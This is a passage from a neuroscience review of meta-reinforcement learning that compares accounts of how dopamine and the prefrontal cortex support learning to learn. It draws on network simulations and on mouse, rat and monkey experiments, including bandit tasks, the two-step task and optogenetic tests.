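Suppose the next three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, the episode then ends, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The return $R_t$ is 0.81. If the critic's estimate was 0.5, the error is +0.31, and the action at the first step becomes more likely even though its payoff came two steps later. The weights $\theta$ move in the direction

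$$\delta_t\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) + \beta_v\,\delta_t\nabla_\theta V_\theta(s_t) + \beta_e\nabla_\theta H(\pi_\theta)$$

The first term trains the actor and the second trains the critic. The third raises the policy's entropy $H$, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, so that the network doesn't settle on one action too early. The constants $\beta_v$ and $\beta_e$, usually both 0.05, weight the last two terms. In most of the simulations the actor and critic share everything except their output layers, so training that improves the value estimates also changes the memory the actor relies on.

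Learning how to learn comes from the training schedule, since nothing in this update specifies it. At the start of each episode, the program picks a task at random from a family and resets the network's activity. The network then acts for a set number of steps before a new task begins.

As in the earlier two-target example, a fixed preference for one side does not increase average reward when each side is better half the time. Weight changes reliably increase reward only if they make later choices depend usefully on earlier outcomes. A network that chooses this way is running a learning algorithm, even if nobody designed it to.

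### The problem with backpropagation through time

To compute the update, the program has to trace each weight's effect on the output back through the network's past activity. Wang and Kurth-Nelson used backpropagation through time, which records the network's activity over 100 to 300 steps and works backwards from the last one. *Generalising E-prop to Deep Networks* (2025) calls this method "wildly implausible" for a brain to implement.

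*Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* (Tsurumi, Kato and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons the method is hard to reconcile with how synapses work. To correct a connection within the cortex, the method needs the strength of the downstream connections from the cortex to the striatum, which a cortical synapse cannot access. The method also adds up errors in reverse order after the events are over, whereas a synapse has to change as events unfold.

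This objection is stronger against the simulations than against the theory. The second premise requires only that learning from dopamine improve the network across tasks, so the simulations can use backpropagation through time in place of whatever rule the brain uses. But this substitution is justified only if a biologically realistic rule could also find weights that implement a learning algorithm, and a weaker rule might never find them.

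Some candidate rules use noise. In node perturbation, each neuron's activity varies slightly at random, and when the outcome is better than expected, synapses change to make the recent variations more likely. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* discusses an earlier study that trained recurrent networks this way, and acknowledges that the method is more realistic than backpropagation through time. However, that study used graded errors instead of the outcomes of discrete choices. It also kept a separate running average of reward for each type of trial, and an animal may not know which type it is in. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) used a similar rule to model dopamine's effect on synapses. The rule alone was not enough to learn the tasks, and the model also relied on simulated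 evolution.

Another approach gives each synapse its own eligibility trace, which a later learning signal turns into a lasting change. *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons* (Bellec, Scherr and colleagues, 2020) used this approach in a method called e-prop, which approaches the performance of backpropagation through time and works for deep reinforcement learning. Its traces resemble the synaptic tags in the newer versions of PBWM. *Generalising E-prop to Deep Networks* extends the method to recurrent networks with several layers. But *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) points out that e-prop still needs a learning signal specific to each neuron, which a single dopamine signal broadcast to every synapse would not provide.

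Feedback from the chosen action is one possible source of that signal. In *How the visual brain can learn to parse images*, this feedback reaches each unit in proportion to the unit's influence on the choice, and a broadcast prediction error then determines the direction of learning. But the feedback runs through an accessory network that mirrors the forward connections, and it is still unclear how the brain would obtain matching weights.

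The model by Tsurumi and colleagues comes closest to the circuit that meta-RL assumes. A recurrent network represents the cortex, its connections to a striatal unit encode value, and dopamine carries the temporal-difference error to both places. The connection from cortical neuron $j$ to cortical neuron $i$ changes by

$$\Delta A_{ij} = \alpha\,\delta_t\,x_j(t-1)\,g(x_i(t))\,c_i$$

where $x$ is a neuron's activity and $g$ is a function of it. Exact backpropagation would have $w_i$, the strength of neuron $i$'s connection to the striatum, in place of $c_i$. Tsurumi and colleagues replaced it with a fixed random number. Their rule also looks back only one step, so it can run while the task is going on.

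Random feedback works here because the rest of the system adapts to it. Over many trials, the striatal weights came to resemble the random feedback, so the feedback became a fair approximation of the weights it had replaced. In a further version of the model, the striatal weights, the feedback and the firing rates all had to be non-negative. The weights and feedback were then roughly aligned from the start, since two non-negative vectors cannot point in opposite directions. These constrained networks generally learned better than the unconstrained ones.

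These networks had between 5 and 40 units, and the basic task was to predict a reward three steps after a cue. They could also learn some hidden structure. In one task the reward came either two or four steps after the cue, and in another it sometimes did not come at all. The networks' errors at late rewards differed between the two tasks in the same direction as dopamine recordings from similar experiments. However, their value estimates got worse as the delay grew to six steps, and none of the tasks required a network with fixed weights to learn a new problem. Tsurumi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether dopamine acts as a prediction error in the cortex. The objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2018. A convincing answer would be a similar rule that trains a network on a long stream of tasks until it can learn with its weights frozen.

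### The inner loop in a two-armed bandit

In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose chances of giving a reward are unknown. For example, one of two arms might give a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, with a coin toss before each episode deciding which is which. The network has trained on many such episodes, and its weights are now fixed.

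Before the first choice, the probability that left is better is 0.5. A reward on the left is three times as likely if left is the better arm (0.75 against 0.25), so it moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75. A second reward on the left moves them to 9:1, or 0.9. Multiplying odds is the same as adding logarithms, so a single activity variable $b$ can keep track:

$$b_t = b_{t-1} \pm \ln 3, \qquad P(\text{left is better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b_t}}$$

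The sign is positive after a reward on the left or a failure on the right, and negative after a reward on the right or a failure on the left. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10.

| Choice | Outcome | $b$ afterwards | Probability that left is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None yet | 0 | 0.50 |
| Left | Reward | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Left | Reward | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Left | No reward | 1.10 | 0.75 |
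| Left | No reward | 0 | 0.50 |
| Right | No reward | 1.10 | 0.75 |

This is the self-connected unit from the discussion of recurrent networks, with its feedback weight set to 1. Its variable $b$ persists between choices and determines the next one, so the unit both stores past outcomes and learns from them. There is no separate store that a learning process reads and rewrites. As in a good learner, the effective learning rate falls as confidence grows, since the first reward shifts the probability by 0.25 and the second by only 0.15. In the last row, the unit also learns something about left from a choice of right, which the simplest learner could not do.

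This illustrates what activity can do, but it is not the verified mechanism of a trained network. Wang and Kurth-Nelson did find that, in networks trained on bandits whose two probabilities summed to 1, activity moved gradually in one of two directions as evidence for an arm built up. A single running variable would produce this pattern, but many other mechanisms would produce a similar one.

Training should produce something close to this calculation because the calculation gives the best predictions on average. Across all the episodes in which a first choice of left pays, a second choice of left pays 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). A network that must predict the second outcome will therefore score best, on average, if it predicts 0.625, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*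 that if the training objective rewards accurate prediction across a family of tasks, its optimum is Bayesian inference with that family as the prior. They know of no theorem that guarantees training will reach the optimum, but in practice it often gets close.

Wang and colleagues compared trained networks with hand-designed bandit algorithms. The networks were trained on 20,000 episodes of 100 choices, with the two arms' reward probabilities drawn independently, and tested on 300 new episodes with frozen weights. The score was cumulative regret, the total expected reward lost by choosing the worse arm. The networks did better than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound), but worse than Gittins indices, the optimal method for this problem. The reported scores average the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, so they reflect what the approach can achieve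 rather than how a typical network performs.

Networks trained on bandits with linked arms, as in the 0.75 and 0.25 example, used the link and performed about as well as Gittins indices. They did worse on bandits with independent arms. The inner loop is efficient because it relies on new tasks resembling the old ones, so it performs worse when they don't.

Another task from the 2016 paper tested whether the inner loop would give up immediate reward to gain information. Of 11 arms, one paid 5 and nine paid 1. The last arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm paid 5. An episode lasted five choices. On average, searching the ordinary arms one by one for the best arm earns 11 per episode, while starting with the informative arm earns 20.55, even though that arm pays the least. The trained network chose the informative arm first and then the best arm every time. Thompson sampling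 and UCB could not use the clue.

### Choice history, volatility and inferred value

The 2018 paper applies the same approach to six sets of experiments on animals and people. For each set, Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained new networks on a family of tasks like the one in the experiments, then froze the weights and tested the networks. They looked for robust qualitative effects and did not fit the model to the data.

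| Simulation | Experiment it imitates | Training episodes | Trials per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choice history | Monkeys (Tsutsui; Lau and Glimcher) | About 15,000 | 50–100 |
| 2. Volatility | People (Behrens) | 40,000 | 200 |
| 3. Inferred value | Monkeys (Bromberg-Martin) | 100,000 | 5 |
| 4. Two-step task | People (Daw) and rats (Miller) | 10,000 | 100 |
| 5. Learning to learn | Monkeys (Harlow) | About 100,000 in each of 32 parallel threads | Up to 6 |
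| 6. Dopamine stimulation | Rats (Stopper) | About 66,700 | 30 |

In the first set of experiments, monkeys chose between two targets with eye movements. In the network's version, a target with baseline probability $p_0$ gives a reward with probability $1-(1-p_0)^{n+1}$ after going unchosen for $n$ trials. If the baselines are 0.4 and 0.1, the poorer target's probability rises to 0.41 after four trials unchosen, so it's worth choosing occasionally. The monkeys divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards each target yielded, and so did the network, even for baseline values it hadn't been trained on.

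Tsutsui and colleagues had also recorded neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex that encoded the last choice, the last reward, the combination of the two and the current value of the options. The network's units encoded all four. Updating the variable $b$ requires the combination, because a reward should raise $b$ after a choice of left and lower it after a choice of right. The match is modest evidence for meta-RL, since any system that solves the task by tracking outcomes must represent such quantities somewhere. The comparison is also loose, because the paper reports the proportion of monkey neurons that encode each quantity but the average strength of the encoding in the network. The simulation does add an explanation of how dopamine could have led neurons to encode these quantities.

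The second simulation concerns volatility, or how often the odds change. Old outcomes lose their relevance faster in a volatile environment, so a good learner should have a higher learning rate there. Behrens and colleagues found that people adjust their learning rates this way, and that activity in the dorsal cingulate cortex tracks volatility. The network completed 100 trials in which one arm's probability stayed at 0.25 or 0.75, and 100 in which it switched between 0.2 and 0.8 every 25 trials. To measure the network's learning rate, Wang and Kurth-Nelson fitted the rule $V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$ to its choices over short stretches. The fitted $\alpha$ was higher in the volatile periods, and about 37 percent of the units tracked volatility. When the researchers lowered the activity of the two units most closely related to volatility, the network learned more slowly, so these units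 were part of the mechanism.

The outer loop's learning rate in this simulation was 0.00005, orders of magnitude below the fitted rates. The two are not directly comparable, because the outer loop's rate scales changes to weights and the fitted rates scale changes to an estimate of value. But the weights were frozen, so the outer loop could not have produced the adaptation. Nobody programmed the network to adjust its learning rate, whereas earlier models had a special mechanism for this. In a similar test in 2016, Wang and colleagues found that the network beat the best fixed-rate learner. Its choices also did not quite fit the simple rule, which suggests that it had learned a somewhat different algorithm.

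The third simulation reproduced Bromberg-Martin's result. After a reversal, the network's prediction errors changed for both cues, although it had experienced the change for only one of them. The network itself outputs the value estimate used to compute these errors, so once its activity represents which cue is currently rewarded, the errors reflect this too. At the start of each trial, the network's activity fell into one of two clusters, one for each arrangement of rewards, and it switched clusters after a reversal.

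The match was imperfect because the monkeys' dopamine response was smaller for inferred changes than for experienced ones, a difference the network did not show. Wang and Kurth-Nelson note that recordings from the lateral habenula of other animals doing the same task fit better. Other theorists had already proposed that the prefrontal cortex or hippocampus supplies dopamine neurons with an inferred state. Meta-RL also explains how the prefrontal cortex could learn that state from dopamine.

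### The two-step task

Researchers use the two-step task to separate model-free from model-based behaviour. In the version given to the network, action A1 leads to state S1 with probability 0.8 and to state S2 otherwise, while action A2 leads to S2 with probability 0.8 and to S1 otherwise. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities have a 2.5 percent chance of swapping on each trial.

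Trials with an uncommon transition distinguish model-free from model-based learning. If an animal chooses A1, reaches S2 through the uncommon transition and gets a reward, a model-free learner will repeat A1 because a reward followed it, while a model-based learner will switch to A2 because A2 is more likely to lead to S2. Humans and rodents typically show signs of model-based behaviour, and so did all eight networks, although they were trained with a model-free algorithm. In the one network that Wang and Kurth-Nelson examined closely, the prediction errors also matched those of a model-based algorithm ($r^2$ = 0.89). They had essentially no relation to the part of the model-free errors that was independent of the model-based errors.

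This result is among the most striking in the paper, but it is easy to overstate. Suppose a network only tracks which state currently yields reward, much as $b$ tracks the better arm, and has learned to choose A1 when that state is S1 and A2 when it is S2. This network will switch actions after a rewarded uncommon transition without planning ahead. In 2016, Wang and colleagues wrote that they suspected their network worked roughly this way.

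For the 2018 paper, the researchers therefore designed a harder test, with 32 connected states and a new arrangement of rewards in every episode. The network had five steps to process the arrangement before it acted. It performed nearly optimally on arrangements it had never encountered, and did better than an agent that always took the shortest path to the largest reward. This is much better evidence of planning than the two-step task provides. People showed a mixture of model-based and model-free behaviour on the two-step task, while the network was more purely model-based, so an account of human choice probably needs some ordinary model-free learning as well.

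### Harlow's monkeys and the cost of training

In 1949, Harry Harlow published a study of what he called learning to learn. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered food. The same object covered the food for six trials, while the objects' left and right positions varied at random, and then two new objects replaced them. At first the monkeys learned each new pair slowly. After a lot of practice, they chose correctly from the second trial on, whether or not their first choice had found the food.

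Wang and Kurth-Nelson recreated the task on a simulated screen with pairs of photographs. The network, which had 256 LSTM units and an image-processing front end, had to turn its gaze to a central cross and then to one of the pictures. The reward was 1 for the correct picture and −1 for the wrong one. In the test, all the pictures were new. The trained networks chose at random on the first trial and almost perfectly afterwards. They did equally well in a variant in which the wrong picture changed on every trial, so they could not have relied on recognising both pictures.

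Only 14 of the 50 networks reached top performance, and the published learning curve averages those 14. The failures may be due more to the training method than to the theory. In an earlier version of the task, Wang and colleagues raised the share of successful runs from 26 to 43 percent by replacing a single LSTM with two stacked ones. Still, the median successful network took 3,413 episodes to get above chance and another 4,875 to approach its best performance, whereas the data from Harlow's monkeys cover 312 pairs of objects.

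Part of this gap arises because the networks had to learn to see, to keep facing the screen and to look at the cross, all of which a monkey can already do or learn quickly. But that mostly explains the first 3,413 episodes. The later episodes, in which the networks learned the structure of the task, still outnumber the monkeys' problems by more than 15 to one.

A better reply is that the monkeys also had experience of learning before the experiment. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes learning as happening on many timescales, with experience at one level making later learning faster. A monkey has presumably learned over years that an object's identity predicts food better than its location. The volatility simulation uses the same reasoning, with training episodes that stand in for the experience people bring to the laboratory. This is plausible, but it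 gives the modeller a lot of freedom. Nobody knows which tasks an animal has effectively trained on, and each of the six simulations used networks trained on the same kind of task they were later tested on. A single network that reproduced all six results after training on a broad range of tasks would be much stronger evidence.

Evolution could also have done some of the training. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) compares the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to learning within one life. This largely removes the problem of how much training is needed, since evolution has spanned an enormous number of lives. But it also changes the theory, because if evolution rather than dopamine shaped the prefrontal learner, the second premise loses most of its importance. A compromise seems more likely, in which evolution provides a network that is already good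 at learning and dopamine adapts it to the tasks of a particular life. The amount of training is therefore a serious problem for a randomly initialised LSTM as a model of how a monkey develops, but a smaller one for the idea that slow learning can produce fast learning.

### Dopamine as an input to the network

Dopamine only changes weights in the earlier simulations, but it has a second role in the last one. The network needs information about recent rewards, and dopamine could deliver it by influencing prefrontal activity directly. Wang and Kurth-Nelson built a variant that receives the prediction error as an input instead of the reward, and it behaved much like the original on the first five simulations.

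In the bandit example, an error can replace a reward because its sign shows whether the chosen arm gave a reward, which is all that is needed to compute $b$. When the probability that left is better is 0.75, the expected reward for choosing left is 0.625. A reward then produces an error of +0.375, and no reward produces an error of −0.625.

In the experiment this simulation imitates, Stopper and colleagues let rats choose between a lever that always gave a small reward and a lever that sometimes gave a large one. Blocking dopamine when the risky lever gave a reward made the rats choose it less, and blocking dopamine when the safe lever gave a reward made them choose the risky lever more. Triggering dopamine release when the risky lever gave no reward also made them choose it more. The usual explanation is that the artificial signals changed synapses, which strengthened or weakened the rats'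 preference for a lever.

For the simulation, the researchers split the network into two LSTMs of 48 units each, one for the actor and one for the critic. Only the actor received the prediction error, because calculating the error requires the critic's output. The safe option gave a reward of 1, and the risky option gave a reward of 4 with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.5. The network made 10 forced choices and then 20 free ones. To imitate the three manipulations, the researchers subtracted 4 from the prediction error after a risky win, subtracted 1 after a safe choice, or added 1 after a risky loss. The network's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats' had.

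The weights were frozen throughout, so the false signals must have worked by giving the inner loop incorrect input about what had just happened. A shift in preference after dopamine stimulation therefore doesn't show that dopamine changed a synapse within the session. It doesn't rule this out either, because a model in which dopamine quickly changes striatal weights would produce the same three shifts.

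## A third account in which cortex learns to predict and striatum learns from reward

In a third account, fast learning still happens in prefrontal activity, but the cortex learns by predicting what the animal will observe next rather than from dopamine. Good predictions often depend on a latent state, so a recurrent cortex that learns to predict well also learns to track that state. The basal ganglia receive this information and learn from dopamine how valuable each situation is and what to do in it.

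Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, illustrate the idea with weekends. The bedroom looks the same on Saturday as on Friday, but a person stays home because they know that the world is in a different state and already know what to do in it. They have not relearned the value of going to work.

This account combines two older ideas, that the cortex builds a predictive model of its inputs and that the basal ganglia learn from reward prediction errors. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues turned them into a working model to explain an experiment in which rewards strongly affected what mice chose next, but artificially changing dopamine at the time of the reward did not.

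### Inferred value in the dopamine signal

Each trial began when a mouse poked its nose into a central port. The mouse then chose the left or right port, which activated either the upper or the lower reward port. For some mice, choosing left activated the upper port 80 percent of the time, and choosing right activated the lower port 80 percent of the time. The other mice had the opposite arrangement. The arrangement never changed for a given mouse.

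The chance of getting water did change between blocks of trials. In some blocks the upper port gave water 80 percent of the time and the lower port 20 percent. In others these probabilities were reversed, and in neutral blocks both ports gave water half the time. A single latent state therefore determined both probabilities.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues recorded 181,323 trials from 18 mice. A reward made the mice more likely to repeat their choice if the transition had been common, and more likely to switch if it had been rare. The networks of Wang and Kurth-Nelson showed a similar pattern, and here too it does not prove that the animal plans ahead. After an unrewarded trial, the mice were about equally likely to repeat their choice whichever transition had occurred, which is surprising because a missing reward is as informative as a reward.

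Two models fit these choices about equally well. One stores a separate value for each port and learns more from rewards than from their absence. The other uses Bayes' rule to track the probability that the upper port is currently better, and treats a missing reward as the same event at either port. Missing rewards are equally common whichever port is better, so they leave this probability unchanged. A reward at the upper port is four times as likely if that port is the better one, so it raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.8.

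The two models differ in how a reward at one port affects the value of the other. In this example, the separate-values model has a learning rate of 0.36, chosen so that both models give the upper port the same value. The inference model ignores the small chance of a reversal.

| | Value of upper port | Value of lower port |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After a reward at the upper port, separate values | 0.68 | 0.50 |
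| After a reward at the upper port, one latent state | 0.68 | 0.32 |

If the mouse reaches the lower port on the next trial, only the inference model predicts a smaller dopamine response when that port lights up. The researchers measured the activity of dopamine neurons in 12 of the mice and dopamine release in the other six. They found the smaller response in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a midbrain region with many dopamine neurons, and in both parts of the striatum they measured. In the nucleus accumbens, the effect changed sign when the outcome arrived. A prediction error should change in this way, because water exceeds a lower expectation by more. The other two regions did not show this change in the same analysis. Dopamine also varied with the recent rate of reward and with movements to one side, so it was not a pure prediction error.

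### Activating and inhibiting dopamine neurons

The researchers then used new groups of mice to test whether dopamine caused the effect of rewards on choices. In some mice, they modified the VTA dopamine neurons so that light could activate or inhibit them. Control mice received only a fluorescent protein. The light came on in a quarter of trials, either 200 milliseconds after the mouse chose left or right, or when a sound announced the outcome.

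| | Activation | Inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | 7, plus 5 controls | 7, plus 5 controls |
| Check that the light worked, in a separate task | Mice poked a port to receive it | Mice became less likely to repeat an action followed by it |
| Light just after the choice | Mice repeated the choice more often (β = 0.091, P = 0.008) | No significant effect |
| Light at the outcome | No significant effect on the next choice | No significant effect on the next choice |
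| Bayes factor for an effect at the outcome | 0.048 | 0.062 |

If activating dopamine neurons at the outcome worked like a reward, it should have made mice repeat their choice after a common transition and switch after a rare one. The estimated effect was −0.011, with a standard error of 0.030, so an effect much above 0.05 is unlikely. By comparison, natural rewards had an effect of about 0.51 in the mice used for recording.

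A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypotheses here were no effect and an effect between zero and the size of the effect of a natural reward. The activation data were about 21 times more likely if there was no effect, and the inhibition data about 16 times more likely. These figures are strong evidence against a large effect but cannot rule out a very small one.

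Activation with light at the outcome made the mice start the next trial sooner. Together with the checks in separate tasks, this makes it hard to attribute the result to weak stimulation.

### How the network model explains the result

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a network with two parts that learn from different errors.

| | Prefrontal part | Basal ganglia part |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 16 recurrent units | 10 units without feedback connections, plus outputs |
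| Input | Current observation and previous action | Current observation and prefrontal activity |
| Output | Prediction of the next observation | Value estimate and action probabilities |
| Error that trains it | Difference between predicted and actual observation | Reward prediction error |

The recurrent units are gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. If $O_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $\hat{O}_t$ is the prediction of it, training adjusts the prefrontal weights to reduce the average of

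$$\lVert O_t - \hat{O}_t \rVert^2$$

The basal ganglia part learns by the same actor-critic method as the meta-RL networks. The prefrontal part also receives information about rewards, because "reward at the upper port" is one of the possible observations. It learns to predict this event, but the size of the reward prediction error does not affect its training.

At the moment of choice, the prefrontal activity represented which port was currently better, even though the next observation, the lighting of the upper or lower port, does not depend on which port is better. The network needs this information one step later to predict the outcome. The information can only come from earlier trials, so the activity has to carry it through the whole trial.

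This is also why the model, like the meta-RL networks, can adapt with fixed weights. After a few rewards at the other port, the prefrontal activity changes, and the basal ganglia part has already learned which choice goes with the new activity.

To simulate activation, the researchers calculated how a positive prediction error would change the basal ganglia weights. An error just after the model chooses left strengthens "go left when both side ports are lit", so the model is more likely to go left on the next trial. An error at the outcome strengthens "poke the upper port when it is lit". This doesn't affect the choice between left and right, so activation at the outcome did not change the model's next choice.

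The match is good but incomplete. The first version of the model learned equally from rewarded and unrewarded choices, unlike the mice. The researchers corrected this by giving the prefrontal part a blank input whenever there was no reward, so this part of the match is not an independent prediction. The model also seems to imply that inhibiting dopamine just after a choice should make a mouse less likely to repeat it, but the mice showed no significant effect.

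The explanation also assumes that a burst of dopamine affects only the latest action. At least 1.4 seconds passed between the choice and the outcome signal. If an eligibility trace had lasted that long, a burst at the outcome should have strengthened the earlier choice too. The newer versions of PBWM rely on long-lasting tags to link a gate opening with a later reward. The mouse result gives no sign of such a link within a single trial, but it does not rule out such tags, because gating may follow different rules from movement and many small changes could add up over training.

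### What the null result rules out

The experiment counts against the view that a reward changes the next choice by causing a dopamine burst that quickly changes synapses. At least in well-trained mice on this task, the reward seems to affect the choice by giving the mouse information about the latent state.

It does not favour the third account over ordinary meta-RL. In both, synapses need not change between trials, so neither requires dopamine at the outcome to influence the next choice. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues present their model as related to meta-RL, but with a different structure and a different kind of learning in the cortex.

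The result is a bigger problem for the variant of meta-RL in which dopamine carries information about rewards to the prefrontal network. That network should treat an artificial dopamine burst at the upper port as evidence that the upper port is good, but the mice did not. A weaker version could still be right, because the mice also heard a sound that signaled the outcome and either tasted water or did not. Their brains might have learned to rely on the sound and the taste, which would make dopamine a redundant input.

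The result is also weak evidence about how the mice learned the task. They had trained for four to six weeks before the main task, and dopamine could have shaped their cortex, their striatum or both during that training. *Lateralized nigrostriatal dopamine pathway activation promotes early reversal learning* (2025) shows that the effect of inhibiting dopamine neurons can depend on the stage of training. The study inhibited these neurons in the substantia nigra, another midbrain region, while mice learned which arm of a maze contained food. When the food first moved to the other arm, the mice had trouble sticking with the newly rewarded choice, but inhibition did not affect later reversal learning.

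Blanco-Pozo and colleagues manipulated neurons in the VTA, but much of the dopamine in the dorsal striatum, where theorists usually place the actor, comes from the substantia nigra. Nigral dopamine could therefore still play a role in trial-by-trial choice. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) reports that dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum does cause learning as mice acquire a visual task, although the signal reflects only some of the cues that a standard prediction error would use.

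### Experiments in which dopamine did change choices

*A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) reviews studies in which stimulating dopamine neurons made monkeys and rodents repeat a lever press or a choice. Most of this evidence is compatible with the network model, in which a dopamine burst strengthens the action just before it. In Stopper's experiment, for example, rats made no other choice between the lever press and its outcome, so the model would also predict a change in preference.

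*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) describes an experiment in which monkeys took 20 to 25 repetitions to develop a preference for an option paired with dopamine stimulation. This looks more like gradually learning the option's value than rapidly switching behaviour after recognising a familiar situation.

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) reports that stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum while mice made a choice gradually biased them towards one side. Stimulation at the time of the outcome had no significant effect in either the tail or the ventral striatum. In a separate task with free choices, however, ventral striatal stimulation biased mice towards the port that triggered it, so the effect of dopamine depends on the task as well as on timing and location.

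The most interesting apparent counterexample comes from Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*. Their mice turned a wheel left or right. One direction produced a tone 70 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, and these probabilities swapped without warning. After the tone, a mouse could lick a dry spout to receive one second of VTA stimulation. The mice followed the reversals with no reward other than this stimulation, which seems to show that dopamine can guide choices from trial to trial.

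But the mice sometimes heard the tone and did not lick. Their next choice was much the same whether or not they had received the stimulation. The value of the tone alone, estimated from the mice's choices, was almost equal to that of the tone with stimulation. Mice that skip a lick may differ in other ways, such as motivation, so the comparison is not randomised. In a second group, the stimulation started automatically with the tone. Removing the tone made these mice much worse at the task, even though the stimulation still arrived immediately after the choice.

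Pan-Vazquez and colleagues conclude that the dopamine stimulation makes the tone valuable and that the mice then work for the tone. This fits the third account, in which an observation can change the next choice without a dopamine burst at that moment. The experiment does not show that the mice inferred a latent state, because it was not designed to distinguish between models of learning. The mice had also learned to follow reversals with sugar water as the reward before the stimulation replaced it.

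The recordings from this experiment support the account's claim that striatum learns from reward. About 20 percent of the striatal neurons encoded the value of turning left or right, even though dopamine stimulation was the only reward. Unexpectedly, these neurons were twice as common in the middle part of the dorsal striatum (27.3 percent) as in the nucleus accumbens (13.6 percent), the main target of VTA dopamine neurons. Dopamine may therefore shape these values indirectly, through cues such as the tone.

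### Prediction and reward as ways to train the cortex

Several experiments since 2018 have found signs of latent states in dopamine signals. In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* (Babayan, Uchida and Gershman, 2018), 11 mice smelled the same odour before every reward. The reward was 1 microlitre of sugar water in some blocks of five trials and 10 microlitres in others. The researchers then occasionally used a block with an amount in between.

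A mouse that has learned only an average value should show a dopamine response that rises steadily with the amount of reward. A mouse that infers which kind of block it is in might instead take 4 microlitres as a sign of a small block, expect 1 on the next trial and be pleasantly surprised to get 4 again. It might take 8 as a sign of a large block, expect 10 and be disappointed. On the second trial of these blocks, dopamine did not rise steadily with the amount, and a model based on inferred states fit it better. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) extends this result to a two-armed bandit in which the better option changes at random. Models that update a probability for each latent state matched the mice's choices and dopamine release better than the alternatives.

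These findings show that some part of the brain infers latent states and that dopamine neurons receive the result, but not how that part learned to infer them. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks using only a reward prediction error. The networks reproduced the dopamine responses from Babayan's experiment and a similar one, and their activity came to resemble the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. In one task, a linear readout of this activity explained 67 percent of the variation in those probabilities, compared with 41 percent before training.

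So a cortex does not need to predict observations to infer latent states. However, these tasks required no choices, and even a two-unit network could estimate value accurately. The smallest networks represented the latent states less fully, because estimating value does not require full information about a state. Reward-based training can save capacity this way, but it may also miss information that a later task requires.

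Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, compared the two kinds of training. One network learned everything from reward, as in standard meta-RL. In the other, a recurrent part learned only to predict observations and rewards, and a separate part without recurrence learned from reward how to act. This division of labour is close to the one Blanco-Pozo and colleagues propose.

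Kuo and colleagues compared each network with the ideal Bayesian learner by training functions to translate the network's states into the learner's and the learner's into the network's. Both translations are needed because a network that simply stored its whole history would contain the right probabilities along with a lot of irrelevant detail. In simple bandit tasks, both networks chose almost optimally, but the predictive network's states were closer to the ideal learner's.

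The difference also affected performance in harder tasks. In a version of the Tiger task, an agent chooses between two doors, one hiding a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen for an unreliable clue, at a penalty of 1. When the tiger could move and the clues were poor, only the predictive network came close to the best possible score. The same was true in a variant of the 11-armed bandit task that Wang and colleagues' network solved in 2016. Kuo and colleagues say this variant gives less structured feedback. The reward-trained network learned to pull the informative arm but did not use the information consistently.

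Training the recurrent part on reward as well did not generally improve its representation. Predictive learning therefore seems a workable alternative to dopamine in the outer loop, and a better one in some difficult tasks. But this evidence only concerns how well the methods work, and the brain may not use the better one.

Predictive training also has part of the same problem with biological realism. A prediction error contains more information than a single dopamine signal, since it shows which parts of the observation were predicted incorrectly. But Blanco-Pozo and colleagues still trained their prefrontal network with backpropagation through time.

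Another difficulty is that dopamine may also take part in predictive learning. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments in which researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned relationships between events. The rats associated the cues before the activation with the events that followed, including events that had no value, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. If dopamine does this in natural learning, predictive learning in cortex and dopamine-driven learning in striatum are less separate than in the model.

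### The hippocampus and latent states

The name "prefrontal" for the predictive part of the model may also be too narrow. In *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024) studied mice choosing between two levers. One lever gave a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, and these odds occasionally swapped without warning. A model that infers which of the two arrangements is in force fit the mice's choices better than one that learns a separate value for each lever.

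The researchers then destroyed excitatory neurons in ventral CA1, part of the hippocampus. The mice's choices became less like those of the inference model and more like those of the simpler learner. To check the effect on dopamine, the researchers made smaller lesions on one side of the brain. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens on that side lost almost all signs of inference. These smaller lesions left behaviour intact, so a change in behaviour is unlikely to explain the change in dopamine.

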